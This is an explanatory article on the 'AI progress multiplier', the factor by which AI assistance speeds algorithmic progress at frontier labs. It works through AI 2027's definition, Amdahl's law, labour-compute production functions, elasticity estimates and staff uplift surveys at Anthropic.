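# The AI progress multiplier: estimating how much AI speeds up AI research inside frontier labs

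## What the progress multiplier measures

The AI progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a laboratory's progress in making better AI. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference to the pace, and a multiplier of 3 means the laboratory makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier counts only progress from better methods, not from using more chips.

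AI systems can do a growing share of AI research, so better AI may make the research faster, and faster research produces better AI sooner. Forecasters care about the progress multiplier because the speed of this feedback loop depends heavily on it. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to AI and its progress accelerates sharply. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defined the multiplier and assigned it values that climb from 5 to 2,000 as the AI systems in the story improve.

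Experts disagree about whether real laboratories are on such a path. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report found that leading companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones. Some observers see this as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others think it is about as significant as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

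### How a laboratory improves its models

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, work mostly by experiment. To train a model, staff run enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of chips and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Researchers call the computing power this takes "compute". A change to the data, the model's design or the training procedure can make the result much better or much worse, and theory seldom predicts which, so staff have to test each change.

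Suppose a team suspects that training on near-duplicate documents wastes compute. The team turns this hunch into a testable claim, then writes a filter and code to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. It trains both models at a tiny scale to find bugs, then at a larger scale to see whether the effect holds. Based on the results, it decides whether to drop the idea, test it further or use it in the next big training run.

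Toner and colleagues divide this work by the two main jobs at such companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write code, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and both involve talking to colleagues and reading other people's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar distinction between experiment selection and experiment implementation. They expect AI to take over implementation earlier, because it is far easier for a program to check whether code works than for anyone to check whether an experiment was worth running.

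In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, one large training run uses most of the chips. Many teams share the rest, which is the laboratory's experiment compute. Each team does perhaps one small-scale training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch errors, and only the ideas that succeed go on to larger tests. Chips rarely sit idle, because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code or studies its latest results. An engineer who finishes the code in a tenth of the time may therefore still have to wait for chips.

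So far AI helps most with engineering, especially coding. A machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives a score, which is far more than he could have built alone. Language models also grade other models' answers and filter training data on a massive scale, work that once needed human judgement.

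### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A laboratory can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Growth in compute comes from money, chips and data centres. Algorithmic progress, which many writers call software progress, is everything that gets more capability out of the same amount of compute, including better architectures, training procedures and data. The filter in the example above counts as algorithmic progress if it lets a model reach the same quality after a shorter training run.

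Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it puts both on one scale. If a company trains a new model with three times the compute of its old one, using methods that need half as much compute to reach the same performance, the new model has six times the effective compute.

The efficiency factor is meaningful only once "the same job" is defined. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, explained in its August 2026 forecast update that measuring software efficiency requires comparing the training compute two methods need to reach the same capability level, and therefore requires a measure of capability. The group now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and assumes in its model that every tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. It also concedes that the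 idea of a single quantity of training compute determining capability looks "increasingly fraught".

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the direction of the comparison. One can measure downwards, by finding how much less compute today's methods need to match an old model, or upwards, by finding how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upward figure may be far larger, since some old methods might never reach the new level with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. A laboratory's algorithmic progress in a given year can therefore look modest or enormous depending on the convention, and the multiplier is somewhat ambiguous too, because it is a ratio of two such rates.

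### The definition of April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier through a thought experiment with two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress as it normally would, and the other is not allowed to. The multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI systems from after 2024 that would bring as much algorithmic progress as one week of work with them. If the restricted project needs five weeks to match one week of the unrestricted project, the multiplier is 5.

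Several conditions keep the comparison from drifting.

- **Compute.** Neither project may scale up its compute by more than a token amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest about 1 per cent for total computing power, and the same limit for the size of the largest training run. Otherwise gains from more chips would leak into a number that ought to track better methods.
- **Staff and chips at the start.** Both projects have the researchers and the compute that OpenBrain would have if past growth had simply continued, without any automation of research. Every real company's multiplier uses that same imaginary staff.
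- **AI in the restricted project.** AI may play only a "static role" there. Researchers may experiment on AI systems, generate synthetic training data with them, or distil a large model into a smaller one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. They may not use AI to choose experiments, to implement them, or to improve the training process.

The comparison uses a projected workforce instead of the company's actual one because Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted a number that depends on the AI and not on hiring decisions. If a company's AI systems did most of the research and it dismissed the people they had replaced, a comparison based on its actual workforce would leave the no-AI version with almost no staff. The multiplier would shoot up although the AI had not changed. Extra chips would cause a similar distortion, because AI systems can use large amounts of compute better than people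 can. As a result, nobody can apply the multiplier to the staff a company employs today, only to a projected workforce that may never exist.

The multiplier already includes delays from waiting for compute. It leaves out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which Kokotajlo and Lifland model separately. It therefore compares the pace of research with and without AI at one moment, starting from the same stock of knowledge. A lab with a multiplier of 5 today could make less progress per month in later years, if the remaining problems were hard enough, and still have a multiplier of 5.

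### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Figures from companies, surveys and commentators for how much AI speeds things up often measure different things. Five kinds of measurement are common.

| Quantity | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on one task | Hours for one task without AI and with it | The rest of the week |
| Coding uplift | Speed of software engineering without AI and with it | Choosing experiments, analysis, discussion |
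| Labour uplift | Output of the whole technical staff without AI and with it | Limits outside their labour, chiefly experiment compute |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of algorithmic progress without AI and with it | Growth in compute |
| Overall acceleration | Pace of all AI progress without AI and with it | Any effect of AI on the supply of chips |

Measuring the time saved on individual tasks gives the largest speedup estimates, because people tend to use AI on tasks where it works. The researcher who reported saving hours in 30 minutes was describing well-chosen tasks.

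Coding uplift is an average over all of software engineering, including the parts where AI helps little. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, stresses that it differs from the increase in code output. That increase equals the speed-up per hour multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. If AI makes an hour of coding five times as productive and engineers respond by coding twice as long, they produce ten times as much code with a coding uplift of 5.

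*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a usable test for labour uplift. The uplift is the X at which a company would be equally happy with its staff using AI or with the same staff working without AI but doing everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration, and separates it from parallel labour acceleration, where the company grows to X times as many people of similar skill. Ten times the staff is worth much less than the same staff at ten times the speed, since many steps of research have to wait for earlier steps. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess at the time was an uplift of about 1.75 for research engineering and about 1.55 for the staff's labour as a whole.

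The post responded to the system card, or safety documentation, for Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which gave a fourfold productivity uplift without making clear which quantity this was. If employees meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, the figure might be unremarkable. If they meant that AI was as valuable as having staff who worked four times as fast, Redwood Research would "radically shorten" its forecast of when AI will automate AI research.

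Labour uplift is larger than the progress multiplier because research also depends on experiment compute. Redwood Research estimates that four times the labour with the same chips brings about 2.15 times the progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, gives an example in which a 50 per cent gain in researchers' productivity makes algorithmic progress perhaps 15 per cent faster. Redwood Research's formula would give 25 per cent for the same gain. Both conversions are guesses.

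Moving from the progress multiplier to overall acceleration takes only arithmetic, once one knows how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its two factors add up. AI assistance speeds up one of them and leaves the other alone:

overall acceleration = (algorithmic share × multiplier) + compute share

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithms and compute each contribute about half of AI progress. A multiplier of 2 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress but leaves compute growth unchanged, so overall progress is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. The result is the same when calculated from a year's growth. Kwa says that compute is currently tripling every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year without AI assistance, effective compute grows ninefold. With a multiplier of 2, algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold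 in a year while compute still triples, so effective compute grows 27-fold. Without AI assistance, the lab would need a year and a half to reach that.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms is itself an estimate. Redwood Research puts it at about two thirds, which turns a multiplier of 2 into an overall acceleration of 1.67 and its own multiplier of 2.15 into roughly 1.75. Doubling overall progress, the level at which Anthropic sets one of its safety thresholds, takes a multiplier of 3 if algorithms account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. A reader who mistakes a "2x" in overall progress for a multiplier of 2 would therefore understate the multiplier by 1 or 0.5, respectively.

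### How the mix of work changes the answer

Even a single worker's speed-up is hard to pin down, because people who get a faster tool do more of whatever it is good at. Suppose a researcher spends 90 per cent of the week on planning and analysis and 10 per cent on writing code. AI then makes coding ten times faster but does not speed up planning and analysis, and the researcher adapts by splitting the week evenly between the two.

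Without AI, the new week's half week of A would still take half a week, and its half week of B, which AI does ten times faster, would take five weeks. The whole output would take 5.5 weeks, so a researcher asked how long it would have taken by hand should report an uplift of 5.5. With AI, the old week's 0.9 weeks of A still take 0.9 weeks, and its 0.1 weeks of B take 0.01. The old workload therefore takes 0.91 weeks, which is only 1.1 times faster.

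Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls them uplift on new tasks and uplift on old tasks, and adds uplift in value, which is how much more the person achieves by whatever standard matters to them. Uplift in value normally lies between the other two. The old-task figure understates it by ignoring the benefit of shifting time towards work that now takes less time. The new-task figure overstates it by assuming the unassisted worker does a list of tasks that nobody without AI would have chosen. Economists face the same problem with price indices, where the measured rise in the cost of living depends on whether they price last year's shopping basket or this year's.

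One can narrow the gap between 1.1 and 5.5 by assuming that the researcher divides the week to get the most research done. Kwa's formula for this case uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Raising coding from 10 to 50 per cent of the week implies that code can replace planning fairly easily, with an elasticity close to 2. The gain in value is then about 1.85. The researcher writes fifty times as much code as before, by coding for five times the hours at ten times the speed, and does little more than half as much planning and analysis. The same week therefore yields figures of 50, 10, 5.5, 1.85 and 1.1. Only the 1.85 resembles labour uplift, and it depends on the researcher having divided the week sensibly.

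That last condition often fails. People misjudge how much AI helps them, they do some of their current work to learn the tool, and, as Kwa notes, writing code is often more fun than it used to be. METR acknowledges that such factors could reverse the usual order of the three measures.

An extreme version is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", which someone takes on only because AI has made it quick. In *Formal Uplift*, which sets out the mathematics behind METR's argument, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working application in one go. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the time they required. For tasks like these, the time an unassisted person would have needed can exceed the real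 gain by an arbitrarily large factor. METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers, gives a laboratory example in which a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken much longer and that hardly matters to the project.

The thought experiment with the two projects measures the value of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare amounts of algorithmic progress, so the unassisted project does not have to reproduce the assisted project's code, dashboards or experiments. It can spend its N weeks on whatever research suits people without AI. Estimates of time saved that are based on an AI-equipped lab's output will therefore tend to overstate the multiplier, even before accounting for experiment compute.

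### The laboratory nobody can observe

No frontier lab works without AI, so how fast its research would go without AI can only be estimated. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it had language models estimate how long software engineers' output would have taken without AI. Epoch AI notes that engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently", and it treats its estimate of the time saved as an upper bound.

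When AI helped little, a forecaster could take the current rate of progress as the rate that people would achieve alone. The AI Futures Project built this approximation into its model but dropped it in the August 2026 update because the assumption is "increasingly false". Part of today's progress already comes from AI, so a model that attributes all of it to people and then adds AI's speed-up counts that part twice and forecasts the arrival of more capable systems too early.

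The baseline for the comparison also varies. In the version with N weeks, Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude only AI systems from after 2024, so the imaginary laboratory keeps its older chatbots and coding assistants. Redwood Research excludes AI assistance altogether, or allows only systems from 2020. Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. At the upper end of that range, switching to a baseline without those tools could raise a multiplier from 1.5 to nearly 2.

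The boundary of the "static role" is unclear. The restricted project may generate synthetic data, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland say elsewhere in the same document that AI systems which build richer and more varied training environments would contribute to progress in a way that "still should count". The employee's thousand generated environments fall somewhere between the two. They add nothing to the multiplier if they are ordinary synthetic data, because the restricted project may have them too, but they add a good deal if they are an improvement to the training process. As laboratories rely more on AI to grade answers and produce training material, a larger part of their progress becomes hard to classify.

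Working habits also make the multiplier harder to measure. Teams that have had AI for two years organise themselves around it: they write less code by hand, hire differently and start projects that would be hopeless without it. If the AI were suddenly removed, they would probably do worse than a laboratory that had never had it, so an experiment like this would overstate the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid part of this problem by allowing any hypothetical new researchers time to settle in. They also recognise that a laboratory with AI may pursue a different research agenda, for instance one that needs more code and fewer chips. They ask forecasters to reduce the difference to a single dimension, though no one has a procedure for doing that.

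At very high values the thought experiment stops working. A multiplier of 100 means that AI finds in one year what people would have found in a century. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to eventually make discoveries that human civilisation would never have made, as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. For those discoveries the multiplier is undefined or infinite. They suggest reading a figure such as 1,000,000 as a loose average over fields in which the multiplier is 1,000 and fields in which it has no limit, though they are unsure how to handle this. They call their clarifications of the definition "inelegant" and invite improvements, and they describe the rule that gives every company the same projected staff and compute as the "least bad solution" they have found.

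## Why faster work does not mean equally faster progress

A lab whose engineers code ten times as fast will not improve its models ten times as fast. Coding is only part of the work, and the experiments that test ideas also need chips, which faster coding does not supply. Forecasters describe the shortfall in two ways. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, treats research as a fixed list of tasks, only some of which speed up. Economists use a production function, which calculates output from a mix of inputs and allows labor to partly make up for scarce chips. The two methods give similar answers for small speed-ups but can differ by a factor of ten or more for large ones.

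### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much sooner a program finishes when only part of it runs faster. Suppose a share p of the total time goes to tasks that become s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If researchers spend 40 per cent of their time on coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, work that took 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 hours for other tasks and 4 for coding. The overall speedup is 100/64, or 1.56 times. Making coding a hundred times faster raises the speedup only to 1.66, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67, because the other 60 hours remain. METR's "uplift on old tasks" follows the same formula.

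*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human review of that code became a new bottleneck. In a hypothetical case where a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, making the writing ten times faster with AI cuts the total from five hours to 1.4. That is 3.6 times faster, but review now takes about 70 per cent of the time, up from a fifth, so better coding tools can save little more. Favaro and Clark describe a similar problem outside engineering, with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the staff can pursue.

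To ease the bottleneck, the company now has an automated reviewer based on Claude, Anthropic's model, read proposed changes before they are merged. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. People still have to find the rest, but the example shows that p, the share of work that AI speeds up, changes as the organisation adapts. A limit calculated with Amdahl's law from last year's division of labour may therefore hold only until the laboratory reorganises.

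A similar limit applies to the methods that research produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two necessary parts whose compute requirements add up, where AI helps to improve only one of them. If each part uses half the compute and AI cuts one part's use to a tenth, training needs 55 per cent of the original compute. Further work on that part can never reduce the total below 50 per cent. Some parts also have a natural ceiling. For example, a low-level program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress on whatever it is good at and the gains then fade as that part stops mattering.

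### Newman's objection to AI 2027

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025), Steve Newman, who writes about AI from outside the labs, applied Amdahl's law to the AI 2027 forecast. By his count, the forecast fits well over a century of unaided human research into a few years, which requires multipliers that eventually exceed 1,000. He argued that such multipliers are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the work, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, as well as the coding and experiments that the forecast concentrates on.

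In the discussion that followed, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last ten. These make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster, however good the AI is at the rest. A multiplier of 2,000 would require the unassisted part to be smaller than one two-thousandth of the work.

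Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a similar objection in their forecast. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, in a lab where researchers spend half their time carrying them out. Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 2. They reply that the multiplier could still be above 2 if the AI chose much better experiments, because choosing experiments that are N times as valuable leads to N times the progress.

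The reply's logic is correct. Progress per month is the number of experiments per month times what the laboratory learns from each. Amdahl's law limits the number of experiments but not how much the laboratory learns from each. In the imagined laboratory, learning three times as much from each experiment would triple progress even if no time were saved. If choosing experiments also became instant, progress would be six times as fast.

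How much this reply helps AI 2027 depends on the stage. Newman objected that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can write the code for them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect implementation to come earlier. The reply therefore offers little support for the forecast's claims about the superhuman coder, an AI that does a laboratory's coding but not its thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that this system makes coding about 100 times faster and algorithmic progress 5 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain in coding yields a fivefold gain overall only if coding takes up 81 per cent of the process. If coding takes up 40 per cent, the overall gain is 1.66. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 by supposing that plentiful engineering lets the laboratory get more out of its chips, for instance by finding bugs before a run starts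 or by stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. Their estimate assumes that labour can partly replace compute, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

Newman's argument about the later stages depended on taking "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that excels at what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the milestone covers every task that would otherwise hold researchers back, so an AI that fails at ten activities has not reached it. The AI must also work 30 times as fast as the best human. If it only matched people's skill at Newman's ten activities but worked 30 times as fast, the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000.

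Newman accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law limits progress once an AI has reached a milestone. He thought the milestones might take longer to reach than he had assumed, because they are so demanding. He still found the very large multipliers hard to accept, but said this "could be a failure of my intuition". His original objection is therefore a better reason to expect the milestones later than to lower the multipliers attached to them. Amdahl's law still describes a lab whose AI does half the tasks very well and the other half badly, but that lab has not reached any milestone after the superhuman coder.

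Greenblatt also imagines a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed. Mathematics would presumably advance more than a thousand times faster, even though it too consists of many different activities. The variety of activities in AI research therefore cannot by itself keep the multiplier small. Unlike pure mathematics, AI research needs compute, so anyone arguing for a low ceiling has to show that better labour cannot make up for a shortage of compute.

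### Labour and chips in one formula

The usual production function for this purpose is

P = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

P is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is labour and E is experiment compute, all relative to a starting level of 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts at the start. σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × E^(1 − a).

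The next table shows the pace of progress when labour changes and compute does not, with equal weights for both.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour 100 times slower | Labour × 2 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with labour's weight in place of the share of time. If that weight is 0.5, quadrupling labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6, the same as making half of the work four times faster. Adding more labour can't raise that factor above 2.

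The elasticity matters little for modest gains in labour. Across the whole range of elasticities, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.33 to 1.46, and quadrupling it multiplies progress by 1.6 to 2.25. But a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies progress by anywhere from 2 to 30. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how much AI helps today and still differ by a factor of fifteen on how much fully automating the staff's work would speed up progress.

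The first column bears on a thought experiment that a commenter posed in the discussion of Newman's follow-up. Imagine a company with the same chips as OpenAI but fewer and less able researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than real ones. It would surely fall far behind. The commenter suggested that if slow researchers reduce progress so much, fast ones should increase it by a comparable amount. In the formula, that holds only at an elasticity of 1, where labour at a hundredth of the speed makes progress ten times slower and labour at a hundred times the speed makes it ten times faster. At 0.5, the slow company makes progress 50 times more slowly, but the fast one gains less than a factor of 2. We would therefore expect the slow company to fall far behind whether or not fast labour helps much. The commenter admitted that the two effects might not be symmetric, but doubted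 that they differ greatly.

Choosing better experiments acts like extra compute in the formula. If researchers learn ten times as much from each unit of compute, E effectively rises from 1 to 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with a hundred times the labour then makes 18 times the progress instead of 1.98 times. This restates Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply that better experiments raise the ceiling on progress. In the discussion of Newman's post, Greenblatt guessed that perfect implementation and much better research taste could make a given amount of compute over 100 times more useful. His guess extrapolates the gap between average and excellent researchers well beyond the best humans, where nobody has any measurements.

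The weight a must also be estimated, and Cunningham and colleagues derive it from what laboratories spend. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between researchers and chips until the last dollar on each brings the same gain. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort grows when the laboratory has 1 per cent more of that input. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, 1 per cent more labour brings about a third of a per cent more effort. The equality is exact only if the laboratory allocates its budget perfectly, but otherwise the shares still show how valuable the laboratory believes each input to be.

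Researchers' salaries also make up a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues. The estimate covers only training costs, not the whole research budget, so it is a rough guide. If labour's weight is one third instead of one half, quadrupling labour gives 1.33, 1.59 and 1.78 times the progress at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. For an uplift of this size, the choice of weight affects the result about as much as the choice of elasticity.

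The two conversions in the previous section fit the formula if we assume an elasticity of 1. Redwood Research's figure of 2.15 times the progress from four times the labour implies a labour weight of 0.55. The example from Lifland and Jurkovic, in which 50 per cent more productivity brings 15 per cent more progress, implies 0.34. They differ mostly in how much weight they give labour, and their weights span the range between the salary share and equal weights.

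AI workers also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split research compute into experiment compute and inference compute, which runs a lab's AI researchers and coding agents. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research compute is fixed, these chips come out of experiments. Suppose a lab gains a hundredfold in labour by moving a fifth of its experiment compute to AI agents. At an elasticity of 0.5, its progress multiplier is 1.59, compared with 1.98 if the agents needed no chips. At an elasticity of 2, the loss is negligible. A lab that expected chips to be the bottleneck would be reluctant to move them out of experiments, so OpenAI's shift is some evidence that its managers value AI labour highly. We can't tell from the hundredfold growth how much of its compute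 now goes to coding, because the starting share may have been tiny.

### What anyone knows about the elasticity

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from how laboratories respond to prices. A company that minimises its costs buys more chips per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to chips, and the elasticity measures how strongly it responds. At an elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of researchers leads to about 20 per cent more chips per researcher. At 0.5, it leads to about 5 per cent more.

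The two specifications they tried disagree, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and a problem that better data would not solve, which is that nobody knows whether the compute a useful experiment needs grows with the size of frontier training runs. Suppose chips become cheaper and a lab buys ten times as many per researcher. If a useful experiment needs the same compute as before, each researcher can run ten times as many experiments, and the lab appears to have replaced people with chips on a large scale. If training runs have also grown tenfold, and an experiment is informative only at some fixed fraction of their size, each researcher runs the same number of experiments as before. The same purchases imply an elasticity well above 1 under the first assumption and a much lower one under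 the second.

Informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland collected are weak evidence for an elasticity of roughly 0.6. Six AI safety researchers said, at the median, that ten times the compute would make their research 1.18 times as fast and that a tenth of the compute would slow it to 0.6 of its current speed. With an elasticity of 1, the cut would slow it only to 0.85. Fitting the formula to both answers gives the lower elasticity. But the poll covered only six people, whose work uses relatively little compute, and they were guessing about situations they had not been in.

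Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on the question in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues list some. Ideally, a laboratory would randomly vary the labour and experiment compute each team gets and compare the results, but this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of some of the people would cost less. The cheapest method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table above suggests that this survey would help little in estimating the elasticity, because managers would have to distinguish 1.33 from 1.46 reliably. It could help in estimating the weights, because the gap between the answers for researchers and for compute would show which input managers think they are short of.

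Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x a year at the frontier. New methods are therefore worth more to laboratories with more compute for training the final model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

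If real algorithms behaved this way, the multiplier would be hard to keep high, because its definition keeps compute roughly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a milder explanation, that labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If so, researchers with fixed compute might look for other kinds of improvement and find them. The historical record fits both explanations, since compute has been growing throughout.

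### The same work sooner, or more workers

The formula has a single quantity for labour, so it treats a staff that works ten times as fast the same as one ten times as large. Redwood Research distinguishes between serial and parallel labour because the two are not equivalent.

Suppose a project consists of ten experiments, and the result of each determines the design of the next. Each experiment needs a day of thinking, a day of coding and a day of running on chips, so the project takes 30 days. If the staff think and code ten times as fast, each experiment takes 1.2 days and the project takes 12. If instead the team has ten times as many people, who can split up the coding but not the thinking, each experiment takes 2.1 days and the project takes 21. The additional people could start other projects, but those would need chips too.

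In one step of their estimate for an AI that replaces the whole research staff, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that every employee works 30 times faster with the same chips. Each employee then has a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour's worth of work. Drawing on their polls, they guess that research on so little compute would run at 22 per cent of its usual speed, which gives a multiplier of about 7 (30 × 0.22). They estimate that also having 30 times as many workers would raise the multiplier by only a further factor of 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6.

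The extra workers still contribute something. They can monitor experiments and stop them when the next one would be more valuable, and they can put far more thought into designing each one and analyzing the results. They can also pursue research that needs few chips, such as theory or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). These are mostly ways of making better use of scarce compute, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the factor of 3 came from brainstorming about them.

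AI assistance today gives researchers both serial speed and parallel labour. They gain serial speed when their code is ready in minutes and they can start the next step sooner, and parallel labour when five agents work on separate problems overnight. Anthropic writes that its people are "both moving faster and covering a broader surface", and a survey answer about output per person will include both effects. If much of the gain comes from the broader surface, the formula will overestimate progress.

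### From a fourfold uplift to a pace of progress

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Anthropic's research staff, who estimated in March 2026 that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower. The next table applies the formulas above to the staff's unadjusted figure, treating it as four times as much labour and assuming equal weights and fixed compute. It also shows the overall acceleration if algorithms account for half or two thirds of AI progress, and the labour uplift that would double the pace of overall progress.

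| Elasticity of substitution | Progress multiplier from fourfold labour | Overall acceleration (algorithms half / two thirds) | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress (half / two thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 / 1.4 | no uplift is enough |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 / 1.67 | 9 / 6.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.63 / 1.83 | 6.1 / 4.7 |

In every case, a fourfold labour uplift falls short of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress. A company can therefore report both that its staff get several times as much done and that its AI progress is far less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This conclusion is fairly robust at a fourfold uplift but much less so at higher ones. If labour and compute are good substitutes, an uplift of 5 or 6 is enough to double progress. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, labour's weight is one third and algorithms account for half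 of progress, doubling takes a 27-fold uplift. If labour and compute are strong complements, progress cannot double until the laboratory has more chips or learns to use them better.

The labour inputs are just as uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimate their labour uplift at 4, but Redwood Research's guess is 1.55, which gives a multiplier of about 1.25 with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. The gap between these estimates matters more here than the choice of elasticity.

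Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate how much productivity rises with each point of model capability. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when measured uplift was not clearly above zero, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent more productivity per point, below the 15 per cent that their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires. They add that 4 is very likely an overestimate, and that research output rises by less than the uplift on people's own tasks, because labour is only one input. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1 in the formula, fourfold labour doubles the pace of research, which would reduce the gain per point from about 9 per cent to a little over 4.

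## Asking lab staff how much faster AI makes them

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a staff poll. Polls are the quickest way to get evidence about labour uplift, because a company can ask its researchers about a new model within weeks of giving it to them, long before anyone could finish an experiment. But the answers are impressions that vary with the wording of the question, and each respondent has to compare their actual work with how they imagine it would have gone without AI.

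### What Anthropic asked

Anthropic included an internal model use survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025. The company had used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not do its researchers' work, but Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview and the models just before it exceed the thresholds for top human performance on all of them. High scores on these tasks are therefore no longer very informative, which has made staff opinion more important.

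Sixteen employees answered the survey for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Their estimates of how much more they could do with AI ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, or from 1.3 to 8 times as much. The median was 100 per cent (twice as much) and the mean was 152 per cent (about 2.5 times as much).

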